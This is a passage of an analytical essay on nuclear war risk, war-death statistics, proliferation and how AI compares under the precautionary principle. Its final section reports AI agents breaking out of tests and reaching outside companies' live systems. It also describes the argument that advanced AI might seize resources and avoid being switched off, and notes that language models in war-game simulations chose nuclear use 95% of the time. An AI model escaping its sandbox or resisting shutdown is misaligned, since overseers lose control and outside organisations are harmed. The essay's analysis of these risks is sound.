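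- 02:25: Screens at the Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, show two submarine missiles, and 18 seconds later 200.
- 02:27: The command sends its bomber crews to their aircraft and tells them to start the engines.
- 02:28: NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything.
- 02:31: The screens show 2,020 missiles from Soviet territory.
- 02:39: After the Pentagon's screens also show an attack, the officer on duty there calls a conference of the command centres.
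- 02:49: The same officer moves the conference up to a more senior level, although everyone on the line already thinks the data are wrong.
- 02:51: A flying command post takes off in the Pacific.
- 02:58: The Strategic Air Command ends its alert, 33 minutes after the first false report.

Three days later, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault, the screens showed another attack, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

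During one of these alarms, Odom phoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, the president's national security adviser, to say that 2,200 missiles were coming. Brzezinski was about to call the president when Odom called back to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive dates these calls to an earlier false alarm on 9 November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates them to 3 June 1980.

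Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told President Carter to expect more false alarms, but argued that the people reading the data would prevent any irreversible step. The political scientist Scott Sagan thinks this was too optimistic, since officers might have reacted more strongly during a political crisis or if the Soviet Union had happened to be testing missiles. Podvig adds that people in such jobs follow checklists that assume an attack could come at any minute. Even so, people in both countries recognised the error before anyone fired.

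They were also working in peacetime, when a false alarm was by far the most likely explanation. Suppose a warning system never misses an attack but gives a false alarm on one night in a hundred, which is close to the two or three computer failures a year that NORAD admitted to. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary night is 1 in 100,000, only about one alarm in a thousand is real. But if a nuclear weapon has already exploded that day and officers now put the chance of another attack at one in ten, the same alarm is real about 92% of the time, so they would have good reason to believe it even if it was false.

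### Can leaders keep a nuclear war limited?

Schelling's image of two enemies in a room full of gasoline illustrates what he called the "threat that leaves something to chance". Because a threat to start a nuclear war on purpose would be hard to believe, a government can instead do things that might lead to one whether it wants a war or not, such as putting its forces on alert or sending troops where they could clash with the enemy's.

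In an example on the History News Network, two people stand at the edge of a cliff. A fall would kill both, and if one gives in, the other wins a large prize. One of them can start dancing closer and closer to the edge. The one willing to take the higher risk of falling by accident wins.

How much risk a government should accept depends on what it could lose. If a war would be 100 times as bad for it as backing down, and it expects the rival to give in if there is no war, any risk of war below 1% seems worth taking. But the rival may reason the same way, and the risk adds up over repeated crises. After 70 crises with a 1% risk each, the chance that at least one has led to war is about 50%.

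This kind of risk is real because leaders don't control everything their forces do. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American forces were trying to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, an officer on board, later described how an American plane blinded the men on the bridge with searchlights. In his account, published by the National Security Archive, the captain might have ordered an emergency dive without thinking, and then nobody would have asked whether the plane was really shooting at them. Arkhipov played down both his own role and how close the captain came to firing the torpedo, but even in his version the decision did not depend on anyone in Moscow or Washington.

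Supporters of limited nuclear war argue that leaders would have strong reason to stop after a first strike, because both sides would have just seen what the weapons do. A state with submarines at sea doesn't have to retaliate immediately, because it can still do so later. Nuclear-armed states have also kept conventional wars limited. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), India even attacked infrastructure related to nuclear weapons during its 2025 war with Pakistan. Pakistan did not use its nuclear weapons, and the fighting stopped within days.

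These are good reasons to think that escalation isn't automatic, but they mostly concern states that had not yet used a nuclear weapon. Schelling thought the line between using none and using one was the most important. He argues in his appendix on limited war that both sides need a limit that is easy to recognise, and that "no nuclear weapons" is the clearest one available. Stopping after two or ten weapons is not as obvious a limit.

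Stopping a war also requires leaders who are alive and can reach their forces, and an attack on command centres could kill them or cut their communications. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for this situation. Once nuclear weapons had exploded and contact with the leadership was lost, a few officers in a deep bunker could send launch orders to the missiles. Perimeter reduced the incentive to attack the Soviet leadership, but it also made a war harder to stop after such an attack.

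### What war games and history can show

Schelling complained in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960) that novelists had been more explicit in print than analysts about how an accidental war might start. Planners have played many war games since then, and the results vary a lot. In Proud Prophet, a 1983 game with senior American officials, limited nuclear strikes grew into a simulated war that killed half a billion people, according to the strategist Paul Bracken. But the political scientist Reid Pauly examined declassified American games from the Cold War and found that the players were generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons at all.

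More recently, researchers at King's College London gave language models simulated crises to manage. AI Frontiers reports that the models resorted to nuclear weapons 95% of the time. That is a good reason to keep the models out of the decision, but it is weak evidence of what a president would do.

War games can reveal routes to escalation that planners had missed, such as a signal that the other side misreads. They can't show how likely escalation is, because the designers choose the crisis and the players know that nobody will die.

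We can't get the probability from history either. The only nuclear attacks in war were on Japan, which had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Any estimate of the chance that one detonation would lead to a large war, whether 10% or 60%, is therefore a judgement. Under the precautionary principle, though, the burden of proof is on whoever says the war would stay small, and the evidence here falls well short of near-certainty.

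### Are war deaths fat-tailed?

Statisticians have used the much longer history of war in general to study how bad the worst wars can get. In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb (2015) collected 565 conflicts between the years 1 and 2015 that each killed more than 3,000 people. To match earlier studies, they counted some mass killings by governments, such as those under Stalin and Mao.

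They analysed death tolls both as historians report them and in proportion to world population. The choice makes a big difference. The Second World War killed about 73 million people, roughly 3% of humanity, which is equivalent to 228 million people in 2015. The An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China killed perhaps 13 million, equivalent to 389 million in 2015, though the true number could be ten times smaller because the estimate relies on old tax records.

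Cirillo and Taleb then fitted a curve to the largest conflicts using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare large events. The curve's shape parameter, ξ (xi), measures how fat its tail is. They estimated it at about 1.5 for the 331 conflicts with more than 25,000 deaths. With a tail that fat, a war ten times as deadly is about a fifth as likely. Any value above 1 also means that the average is infinite, so the average of past wars would keep jumping upwards as new extreme wars occurred.

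An infinite average is impossible, because a war can't kill more people than exist. Cirillo and Taleb therefore stretched the scale so that the world's population, which they call H, sits at infinity. If Y is the number of deaths and L the smallest number they count, the new variable is

Z = L − H × log((H − Y) / (H − L))

For most wars, Z is almost the same as Y, but Z grows without limit as Y approaches H. They fitted the curve to Z and converted the result back into deaths. For conflicts with more than 145,000 deaths in 2015 terms, this gave an average of about 37 million deaths, compared with 18 million in the historical record. By their estimate, the historical average is only about half the true average for wars above that threshold.

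The fat tail doesn't depend on a few doubtful numbers. ξ stayed above 1 in more than 99% of 100,000 samples, each made by randomly removing up to 10% of the large conflicts. It fell below 1 only when most of the conflicts removed were among the very largest, such as the world wars.

The study was partly a reply to the psychologist Steven Pinker, who argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence, including war, has declined. Cirillo and Taleb found no trend in the number of large wars over the past 500 years. By their count, wars with at least 5 million deaths have started about 93 years apart on average. If such wars start at random at that rate, the chance of going 60 years or more without one is about 52%, so the peace since 1945 could easily be luck.

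This is a strong reply to anyone who cites the decades since 1945 as proof that large wars have become less likely, but it doesn't prove that the risk has stayed the same. The paper says that the data are not evidence for or against a change. The later version in Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) says flatly that the risk has not been decreasing, which seems to go further than the evidence. Pinker also has arguments that don't rest on the length of the peace, such as the growth of trade and democracy, and he accepts in his book that the sizes of wars are fat-tailed.

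Other researchers have found similar tails. Cirillo's section of the review *Forecasting* (2020) cites Aaron Clauset, who calculated in 2018 that the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically clear trend.

War deaths are therefore very probably fat-tailed, which fits Taleb's remarks about war in interviews. But almost all of these conflicts took place without nuclear weapons, and none killed more than 19% of the world's population. Cirillo and Taleb also write that people now have the technology to kill everyone, which their data can't test. They support this claim by arguing that the world is now more connected, so a war in the Middle East could in principle start a world war, whereas a war in ancient Italy could not affect people in Australia.

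### Does a small yearly risk make nuclear war inevitable?

By the accumulation formula, a constant 1% risk of nuclear war each year gives about a 63% chance of at least one war within a century. If the risk starts at 1% a year and halves every 20 years, the chance that nuclear war never happens is about 75%. That chance falls to about half if the risk takes 50 years to halve, and to a little under a quarter if it takes 100 years.

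War can still be certain eventually, though, even if the yearly risk never stops falling. Suppose the risk is 1 in 100 in the first year, 1 in 101 in the second, 1 in 102 in the third, and so on. The chance of avoiding war for n years is then 99/(99 + n), which is about 50% after 100 years, 9% after 1,000 and 1% after 10,000, and keeps falling toward zero. If the years are independent, war is eventually certain when the yearly risks, added up over an endless future, have an infinite total. In the case where the risk halves every 20 years, the total is only about 0.29.

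These are risks of nuclear war, which would not necessarily lead to permanent collapse. If one nuclear war in ten did, a 1% yearly risk of war would mean a 0.1% yearly risk of permanent collapse.

The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon in 1949, so a war between nuclear-armed states has been possible for 77 years.

| Yearly risk of nuclear war | Chance of 77 years without one | Chance of at least one in the next 100 years |
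|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 99% |
| 1% | 46% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 93% | 10% |
| 0.05% | 96% | 5% |

The record is good evidence against an average risk as high as 5% a year. But it hardly distinguishes 1% from 0.1%, and that difference matters a lot over the next century. Someone who initially thought 5%, 1% and 0.1% were equally likely should now assign a probability of about 1% to the highest figure, 33% to the middle one and 66% to the lowest. Their average estimate would fall from about 2% a year to a little under 0.5%.

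The record may also be biased, since only people who are alive can look back on 77 years of peace. The bias is probably small, because most nuclear wars would leave survivors. A bigger problem is that the risk has surely changed from year to year. It must have been much higher in October 1962 than in 1995, so an average over the whole period may be a poor guide to 2026.

Published estimates cover about the same range as the lower rows of the table. Two models put the risk of full-scale nuclear war at about 1% a year, according to *Preliminary Automated Determination of Edibility of Alternative Foods* (Pearce, Khaksari and Denkenberger, 2019), a study of whether people could eat maple leaves after a catastrophe. The 2022 tournament's forecasts of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100, spread evenly over the years, come to about 0.05% a year for the superforecasters and 0.1% for the specialists. These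 figures are lower partly because they count only catastrophes that kill at least a tenth of humanity, which not every nuclear war would do.

Supporters of deterrence reply that these figures leave out the wars that nuclear weapons prevent. The great powers fought each other twice between 1914 and 1945 and have not fought a major war directly since the early 1950s, when American and Chinese armies met in Korea. A conventional world war as deadly as the Second, in proportion to population, would now kill about 260 million people. If deterrence prevents one such war per century, the risk of a nuclear war that killed 5 billion people would cancel out the benefit at about 0.05% a year, roughly the superforecasters' figure. If the nuclear war killed 500 million, deterrence would save lives on balance at any risk below about 0.7% a year.

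So the argument could succeed under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, depending on how bad a nuclear war would be. But if the peace since 1945 is too short to show that war has declined, it is also too short to show that nuclear weapons prevented war. Under the precautionary principle, preventing a war the world could recover from would never justify risking ruin.

Nuclear war is inevitable unless the risk keeps falling quickly, and the Arms Control Association thinks the risk is rising. The United States, Russia and China are modernising their arsenals and using AI to process military information faster, which could leave leaders less time to think. The association recommends giving up plans for prompt retaliation and adding automatic "firebreaks" that would block AI systems from escalating.

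Measures like these could reduce the risk in each crisis, but not to zero while states still depend on deterrence, because a nuclear threat works only if somebody might carry it out. To keep the total risk low over centuries, governments would also have to make crises between nuclear-armed states increasingly rare.

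## How do nuclear weapons spread, and does AI spread the same way?

Crises between nuclear-armed states are harder to prevent when more states have the weapons. But proliferation is less obviously a form of spreading than drifting soot is, because bombs don't reproduce and a government has to decide to build each one.

### Spread by infection and spread by decision

The ability to make a bomb spreads only when a government decides to acquire it, pays for it and succeeds. Other governments can influence that decision with threats, payments or promises of protection. Those methods don't work on a virus, which spreads whether or not anybody wants it to.

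Genetically modified crops, the main example in the 2014 paper, seem closer to the infection, since their pollen spreads without anyone deciding to spread it. But Taleb and colleagues also worry about farmers' choices. They object to monoculture, the planting of a single crop over large areas, and note that almost 90% of American corn and 94% of soybeans were genetically modified in 2014. The crops reached those shares because farmers bought the seed, not because pollen spread.

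The paper's other examples of fat-tailed events include financial crises, which also spread through decisions. Depositors who see others emptying their accounts have good reason to do the same. Taleb and colleagues say interdependence comes from "the coupling of behavior in different places", which describes frightened governments as well as depositors. The paper's careless pedestrian has no such effect on other people. So the test seems to be whether an event in one place makes similar events more likely elsewhere, regardless of how it does so.

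Countries have sometimes built nuclear weapons because a rival had them. The Soviet Union built its bomb in response to the American one, India was responding partly to China, and Pakistan to India. But countries have often not responded this way. Egypt did not build a bomb after Israel did, and neither South Korea nor Japan has built one since North Korea's first test in 2006.

Proliferation also differs from soot because it spreads only the means of causing harm, while soot carries the harm itself to other countries. A state that never uses its bombs may never hurt anybody with them. In the formula for accumulating risk, proliferation adds exposures. States can also reverse proliferation, as South Africa did when it dismantled its six bombs around 1990.

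### Why so few states have the bomb

The hardest part of making a nuclear weapon is getting the plutonium or highly enriched uranium. More than four-fifths of the Manhattan Project's money went into producing these materials, and only about 4% went to Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs.

Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically the same and only slightly heavier. Most enrichment plants separate the two by spinning uranium gas in thousands of centrifuges. By the standard formula, producing 25 kilograms of 90% enriched uranium, roughly enough for a simple bomb, takes about 4,800 separative work units, the measure engineers use for enrichment effort. About three-quarters of that work is done when the uranium reaches 4%, the level for reactor fuel, because the plant has removed most of the uranium-238 by then.

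Kristensen and Korda list 14 states with significant enrichment plants, of which 11 have a plant in operation. North Korea's plant at Yongbyon can do 8,000 to 16,000 units of enrichment work a year, enough for two or three bombs. The civilian plant at Gronau in Germany can do 3.6 million a year, enough for about 750 bombs if Germany reconfigured it. A plant that is tiny by commercial standards can therefore support a weapons programme, and a small plant is easier to hide.

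Even so, enrichment is easier to detect than the later steps. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, explain that making fissile material gives off detectable emissions or needs large buildings, whereas a team can assemble the weapon itself in a small laboratory. Inspectors therefore concentrate on the material. They have still missed secret work, most seriously Iraq's large programme, which was discovered only in 1991. Since then, other governments and inspectors have exposed secret work in Iran, Syria and North Korea.

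Discovery of a nuclear program can lead to an attack. Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and again in early 2026. Kristensen and Korda describe the status of Iran's enrichment plants since the strikes as uncertain.

Several countries have the means to build a bomb and haven't done so, so scarcity can't be the whole explanation. Germany, the Netherlands and Brazil all run enrichment plants. Japan owns 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium and keeps 8.6 tonnes of it in Japan. The plutonium in Japan would be enough for about 1,000 bombs at 8 kilograms each, the amount international inspectors use for planning, although it comes from power reactors and is less suitable than weapons-grade material. Allison and Herzog count roughly ten technologically advanced states that know how to produce fissile material and have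 chosen not to build weapons.

Part of the reason is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, whose non-nuclear members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections of their civilian nuclear plants. The treaty reassures each member that its neighbours are probably not building bombs either. Germany, Japan and South Korea also have American promises of protection, so they have less need for their own weapons. Allies that depend on American troops are also easier to pressure. South Korea gave up a secret weapons programme in the 1970s after the United States pressed it to do so.

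Both of these restraints look weaker than they did. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), a press release from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reports that the treaty's review conference in May 2026 was the third in a row to end without an agreed final document. Germany and other European states want nuclear-sharing arrangements with France and Britain in addition to those they have with the United States. This could be an alternative to building their own bombs, but it also suggests that they trust the American promise less. Other governments will also have noticed that Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s in return for assurances, and that Russia later invaded it.

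### Kennedy's warning and the number of pairs

In 1963, four states had nuclear weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. At a news conference on 21 March that year, President Kennedy said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. He also thought a president in the 1970s might face a world with as many as 25 (Kennedy, 1963, *The President's News Conference*).

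By 1975, at most seven countries had nuclear weapons, counting Israel, which has never admitted to having them, and India, which had tested a device the year before. Nine have them now, up from four in 1963. That is a net increase of about one country every 13 years, which would be very slow for an infection.

Kennedy's numbers were a conditional warning, though people often cite them as a failed prediction. He was answering a question about a nuclear test ban and said this could happen "unless we are successful". The superpowers agreed on a partial test ban that August and on the Non-Proliferation Treaty five years later, so the low number of nuclear states today is compatible with his warning. It doesn't prove that the treaties worked, since some of the states he had in mind might have decided against the bomb anyway.

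One reason to fear the spread of nuclear weapons is that the number of pairs of nuclear-armed states that could fight each other grows faster than the number of such states. With n states there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so nine states make 36 pairs and twenty make 190.

Most of these pairs, such as Britain and France, are not hostile. By a rough count, seven pairs might plausibly fight today: the United States with Russia, China and North Korea; India with Pakistan and China; and Russia with Britain and France. How this number changes as more states acquire nuclear weapons depends on which states they are hostile to. The table shows two possibilities. In the first, the average number of nuclear-armed rivals per state stays the same as now. In the second, the share of all pairs that are hostile stays the same.

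| Nuclear-armed states | All pairs | Hostile pairs, same number of rivals per state | Hostile pairs, same share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 36 | 7 | 7 |
| 15 | 105 | 12 | 20 |
| 20 | 190 | 16 | 37 |
| 25 | 300 | 19 | 58 |

If each hostile pair of nuclear states had an independent 0.1% chance of nuclear war every year, the total yearly risk would be about 0.7% now. With twenty nuclear states, it would be between 1.6% and 3.6%. The lower figure may be more realistic, because most states' enemies are nearby. But states that want a bomb usually have an enemy in mind, so new nuclear states are unlikely to be the most peaceful in the group.

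These wars would mostly be small at first. A war between two new nuclear powers with ten bombs each could not by itself cause a nuclear winter, and it would threaten the whole world only if it drew in states with large arsenals.

### Would more nuclear states mean fewer wars?

The calculation assumes that nuclear weapons don't change how likely a pair of enemies is to fight. Kenneth Waltz, an influential international relations theorist, thought the weapons make war much less likely. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981), he argued that leaders start conventional wars because they can hope to win without heavy losses, but that even an optimistic leader can see that a war against a nuclear-armed enemy might destroy his country.

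Waltz also thought that deterrence is easy. A state needs only enough weapons that some would probably survive an attack, even if its enemy has more, and the attacker can never be sure of having found them all. He expected rulers of poor or unstable countries to be careful because, like anyone else, they want to stay alive and in power. He wanted the weapons to spread slowly, so that states had time to adjust.

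Scott Sagan, who debated Waltz in their 1995 book, replied that organisations control nuclear weapons and don't always do what a sensible leader would want. Military officers may favour attacking an enemy before it can build its own bomb. They may also keep weapons where they are easy to destroy, because that suits their routines. A new nuclear state with a military government and little money might have all of these problems.

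His best evidence is from the United States, which had more money and experience than any new nuclear state would. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder and raised the alarm. A miswired alarm at an airfield in Wisconsin then gave the signal for war, and pilots there started to move their nuclear-armed fighters towards take-off. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

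Sagan and Waltz disagree about what such accidents show. Waltz stresses that none of them led to nuclear war, while Sagan thinks each shows a way it could have. India and Pakistan provide evidence for both views. They fought in the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999, a year after both tested nuclear weapons, although Waltz's theory suggests they should have been too afraid to. But the fighting stayed limited, as it did when they fought again in 2025. SIPRI reports that both sides took steps to avoid escalation that year, though its director says the conflict challenges the logic of deterrence.

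Waltz could be right about the usual case, and the precautionary principle could still count against letting nuclear weapons spread. If they prevent many moderate wars but occasionally allow an enormous one, the record will look good until the enormous one happens, much as the banking system looked stable before 2008. Waltz would need to show that deterrence almost never fails between any pair of states, however poor or badly run. Sagan's objection holds if even a few organisations fail in the ways organisations often do.

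### Training is expensive and copying is cheap

Advanced AI also has a bottleneck, but at a different stage. To train a leading model, a company needs tens of thousands of advanced chips, enough electricity for a small city, and engineers who know how to use the chips. Training produces a file, the model weights.

A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, is a one-terabyte file, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. A connection of one gigabit per second can send it anywhere in the world in a little over two hours. The recipient still needs a server with perhaps ten high-end chips to run the model. That is expensive for one person, but a company or a criminal group can easily afford it, and a cloud provider may rent one out by the hour. Running thousands of copies at once would take far more hardware.

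Someone who steals an AI model's weights has the finished product, unlike someone who steals a bomb design and still has to find the uranium. Makrehchi similarly contrasts the rare materials that fission requires with AI models, which spread cheaply after release, and concludes that treaties may be too slow for AI.

Copying is also harder to undo. Inspectors could visit South Africa, examine its production records and assess whether all its highly enriched uranium was accounted for. A company that wants to withdraw a model's published weights can't find out how many people have kept a copy.

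Developers often publish their models' weights, so nobody needs to steal them. As AI Frontiers points out, many advanced models are at least partly open source, so people can easily download, copy and modify them. If open models follow closely behind the best closed ones, a dangerous ability that first appears in a closed model will soon appear in one that people can download.

Like nuclear weapons, AI spreads partly through people's decisions, since somebody has to release, steal or download each copy. But with AI these decisions take little effort to carry out, and a single release can serve every user in the world. AI systems that copied themselves without anyone's help would spread more like an infection. Competition also links one company's decisions to another's, because a company that sees a rival release a strong model has a reason to hurry its own.

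### The case against non-proliferation as a model

In June 2025, AI Frontiers published a guest commentary arguing that non-proliferation is the wrong framework for AI. It gives three reasons.

- AI has a much wider scope. Nuclear technology has one dominant strategic use, and nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy. AI is useful in almost every industry.
- AI has no input that governments can keep from others as they can keep enriched uranium. The non-proliferation system works like an export cartel, and a cartel fails if outsiders can get what they need elsewhere.
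- AI's strategic value is gradual. A state either has the bomb or doesn't, and even an old, crude one changes how other states treat it. A slightly better AI model is only slightly more useful.

The commentary recommends regulating AI through bodies that set standards for technologies many people already have, such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization.

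The argument from scope shows that restricting AI would deprive people of a great many harmless uses, but not that the harmful uses are minor. The argument from gradual value is about the advantage a state gains over its rivals, and danger may not increase as gradually. A model that can almost guide an amateur through making a pathogen may be harmless in that respect, while a slightly better one is not. The commentary accepts that superintelligence might give its first owner a lasting lead, but calls the idea ambiguous and unproven.

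The argument about inputs is the most important of the three, and the usual reply is that advanced chips can serve as the bottleneck AI otherwise lacks. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the best chips and depends on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML, while Nvidia dominates chip design. Judged by the number of suppliers, chips are easier to control than uranium enrichment, for which 11 states have working plants.

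Hatz describes several proposals that build on this. The most explicit is Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", named after Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology. Member states would regulate the most advanced AI at home, share its benefits widely, and jointly restrict the supply of chips to non-members. Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors would add security for the chips and model weights. Critics object that a club of rich states would keep all other states permanently behind, which is also a common complaint about the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

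AI Frontiers gives four reasons why controlling chips may not stop AI from spreading. Smugglers have already taken large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips into China. Chinese companies have a strong incentive to learn to make their own. Better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips. And if open models are good enough for most military and criminal purposes, people who want to misuse AI won't need a stockpile of chips.

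The first three answers seem to show that people evade chip controls and that the controls lose effect over time, as nuclear controls do. Pakistan got its centrifuge technology partly through theft, and North Korea built a bomb despite sanctions. Still, slowing the spread to one new nuclear state every 13 years has been very valuable. The commentary itself says that export controls provide time, and that the question is how to use it.

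The fourth answer is harder to deal with, because chip controls mainly affect who can train a model and how many copies they can run. They do little about a model that somebody has already released. A government that wanted something like nuclear non-proliferation for AI would also have to guard model weights and persuade every capable developer not to publish theirs. Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues think the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep the group of nuclear states small. The United States and China don't yet have a similar shared interest in AI, or at least don't agree on what it would be.

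### If the bomb had been easy

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had needed no scarce ingredient. He imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found a simple way to release the energy of the atom, such as passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. With these "easy nukes", as he calls them, anyone who wanted to destroy a city could have done so in an afternoon.

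Deterrence would not stop people who were willing to die, and inspectors could not monitor every kitchen where someone might build a bomb. If one person in a hundred million set off a bomb each year, a world of about 8.2 billion people would have 82 explosions a year. If each bomb were the size of the Hiroshima bomb and hit a dense city, the higher soot estimates imply about 4 Tg of soot a year, not much less than the famine studies assume for a war between India and Pakistan. Together, these local attacks could harm the whole world even if none led to another. Bostrom concludes that a civilisation in this position would probably be devastated unless it had extremely effective policing, with far more surveillance than most people would now accept.

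The thought experiment helps separate the effects of luck from those of good policy. Treaties and guarantees have persuaded a few dozen capable governments not to build the bomb. They could not have persuaded everyone on Earth, and they didn't have to, because enriching uranium happens to be difficult. The thought experiment doesn't show that AI will make any weapon easy to build. According to AI Frontiers, it is still uncertain whether AI gives unskilled people the knowledge to make weapons of mass destruction, and a country can also get closer to such weapons by training more physicists, though nobody regulates physicists as weapons.

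AI's effect on the spread of weapons probably differs by weapon. An AI model can't supply enriched uranium, so a terrorist with excellent instructions for a nuclear bomb would still lack the main ingredient. But AI could help states build and hide enrichment plants. Allison and Herzog modelled a competition between technologies that help states conceal a weapons programme and technologies that help others find it. They assumed a 5% chance each year that some state makes a secret attempt. Over ten years, the chance of at least one undetected success was 16% if AI progress levels off and 33% if it is very fast. It rose to 76% if fast progress also leads more states to try. Large early investments in detection cut the chance to almost nothing if AI progress levels off, but only from 33% to 32% if it is very fast. Allison and Herzog chose the starting values of their indices for plausibility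 and say the model is not a prediction, so the comparison between scenarios is more informative than any single percentage.

A pathogen needs a laboratory and some practical skill, but no material as rare as plutonium. A cyberattack needs only computers and knowledge of how to break into other people's. Of the three, cyberattacks have the requirements closest to those of Bostrom's easy bomb. But the damage is usually easier to repair, and defenders can download the same models as the attackers.

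## How do reactors, weapons and AI score on the same test?

The precautionary principle covers a technology only if its harm could reach the whole world and could not be undone. AI may spread more easily than the bomb, but that alone doesn't bring it under the principle. The table applies the four criteria to a power reactor, a single warhead, an arsenal of hundreds or thousands of warheads, and advanced AI. "Disputed" marks entries where well-informed people disagree about the facts.

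| | Reactor | Single warhead | Large arsenal | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide reach | No, severe harm stays regional | No | Yes, if enough cities burn (disputed) | Possible by several routes (disputed) |
| Irreversibility | Very long-lasting but not permanent | No, cities can rebuild | Possible permanent collapse (disputed) | Permanent only if people lose the ability to correct it (disputed) |
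| Propagation | Weak | Only if governments retaliate (disputed) | Through retaliation and soot (disputed) | Strong for pathogens and software, unclear otherwise (disputed) |
| Growth of harm with quantity | Small amounts stay local, large amounts may not (disputed) | Blast area grows more slowly than yield | Steep at first, flatter once the densest cities have burned | No known safe amount (disputed) |

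### Reactors, warheads and arsenals

The reactor entries are based mainly on Chernobyl, the worst reactor accident so far. In 1986, an explosion and fire there spread radioactive material over much of Europe, and instruments detected traces of it across the Northern Hemisphere. Such traces may do almost no harm. The worst contamination was in parts of Ukraine, Belarus and Russia. In 2005, a group of UN agencies and governments estimated that the radiation would eventually kill up to about 4,000 of the most exposed people. Some estimates for the whole of Europe run into the tens of thousands of deaths.

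Much of the remaining contamination is caesium-137, half of which decays every 30 years. About a thousandth is left after 300 years, so the land recovers, but far too slowly for the people who had to leave.

One reactor accident doesn't normally cause another. Three reactors melted down at Fukushima in 2011, but the same tsunami had knocked out power to all three, and reactors in other countries kept running. Shared causes matter for Taleb's idea of using a thousand reactors, which works only if they fail independently. The last reactor entry is disputed because Taleb and colleagues would apply the principle to large amounts of nuclear energy without saying how much counts as large, and Taleb and Read have since disagreed about reactors.

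A single warhead has a limited reach because its blast spreads out in three dimensions. The distance at which the blast does a given amount of damage grows with the cube root of the yield:

damage radius ∝ yield^(1/3), so damaged area ∝ yield^(2/3)

A 15-megaton bomb has a thousand times the yield of the 15-kiloton Hiroshima bomb, but its blast reaches only ten times as far and covers a hundred times the area. Hiroshima's population had recovered to its pre-war level by the end of the 1950s.

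The dispute about soot makes it uncertain whether using a large arsenal would cause worldwide harm, and it is even less certain whether that harm would be irreversible. The Wall Street Journal's *One Nuclear War Can Ruin the Whole Climate* (2025) claims that a nuclear winter "would destroy civilization beyond repair within months or years". That is much more confident than the evidence allows, since places like New Zealand could probably feed themselves, though nobody can show that the survivors would rebuild.

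Some nuclear exchanges may well be too small to cause a nuclear winter. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) asked researchers whether such exchanges exist, given that any of them could escalate, and whether studying them makes the use of nuclear weapons more likely. An exchange that produces too little soot to cause a nuclear winter may still be unsafe because of how people react to it. People have often had the chance to react badly. A commission set up by the medical journal The Lancet counted 21 nuclear close calls between 1948 and 2010, or one every three years, according to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity*.

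### Loss of control

The AI column is harder to fill in because AI could cause worldwide harm in several ways that have little in common. In the best-known scenario, an AI system pursues a goal its developers didn't intend, and people can't stop it.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, explains the two claims behind this scenario. The orthogonality thesis is that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, including a harmful or pointless one. The instrumental convergence thesis is that very different goals lead to some of the same intermediate steps, such as getting resources and avoiding being switched off. In an example attributed to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, people ask an advanced system to prove a mathematical conjecture, and it takes over the Earth's resources to build computers for the job.

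There is now some evidence for the early steps. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test and attacked the company Hugging Face. Jagannathan (2026) reports in *Why AI should worry us more than nukes* that Anthropic's models also left their testing areas and reached the live systems of three outside organisations. So developers can't always keep an agent inside a test, even when they try.

The later steps are conjecture. No AI system has kept itself running against determined opposition, or kept enough money and machinery to operate without people. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over its safety practices, has written that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios" of how AI would end humanity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026). For most risks, the lack of a detailed scenario would be a serious weakness in the argument. Taleb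 and colleagues don't require one, but they do require evidence that the harm would spread through the whole system. An internet connection gives an AI system a way to spread, but not necessarily faster than people can cut it off.

Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a cybersecurity researcher who sits on a risk council at OpenAI, told the Los Angeles Times that the doomsday arguments are "sci-fi" and help AI companies recruit. He may be right about the companies' motives, but we can't tell from those motives whether the arguments are wrong.

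The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a more substantial reply in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that an AI system would have to prove reliable on less important tasks before anyone gave it power over something important. A system that could misunderstand an order for paper clips so badly that it destroyed the world would have failed on those earlier tasks, so nobody would have given it that power. They also think people can control AI with familiar methods, such as auditing, monitoring and access limits, without first making sure that it has good goals.

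The 2026 incidents weaken this reply but don't refute it. The agents reached systems that nobody had let them into, but the damage was limited and nobody had put those agents in charge of anything vital. I expect both camps to cite the same incidents for some time.

### Pathogens and cyberattacks

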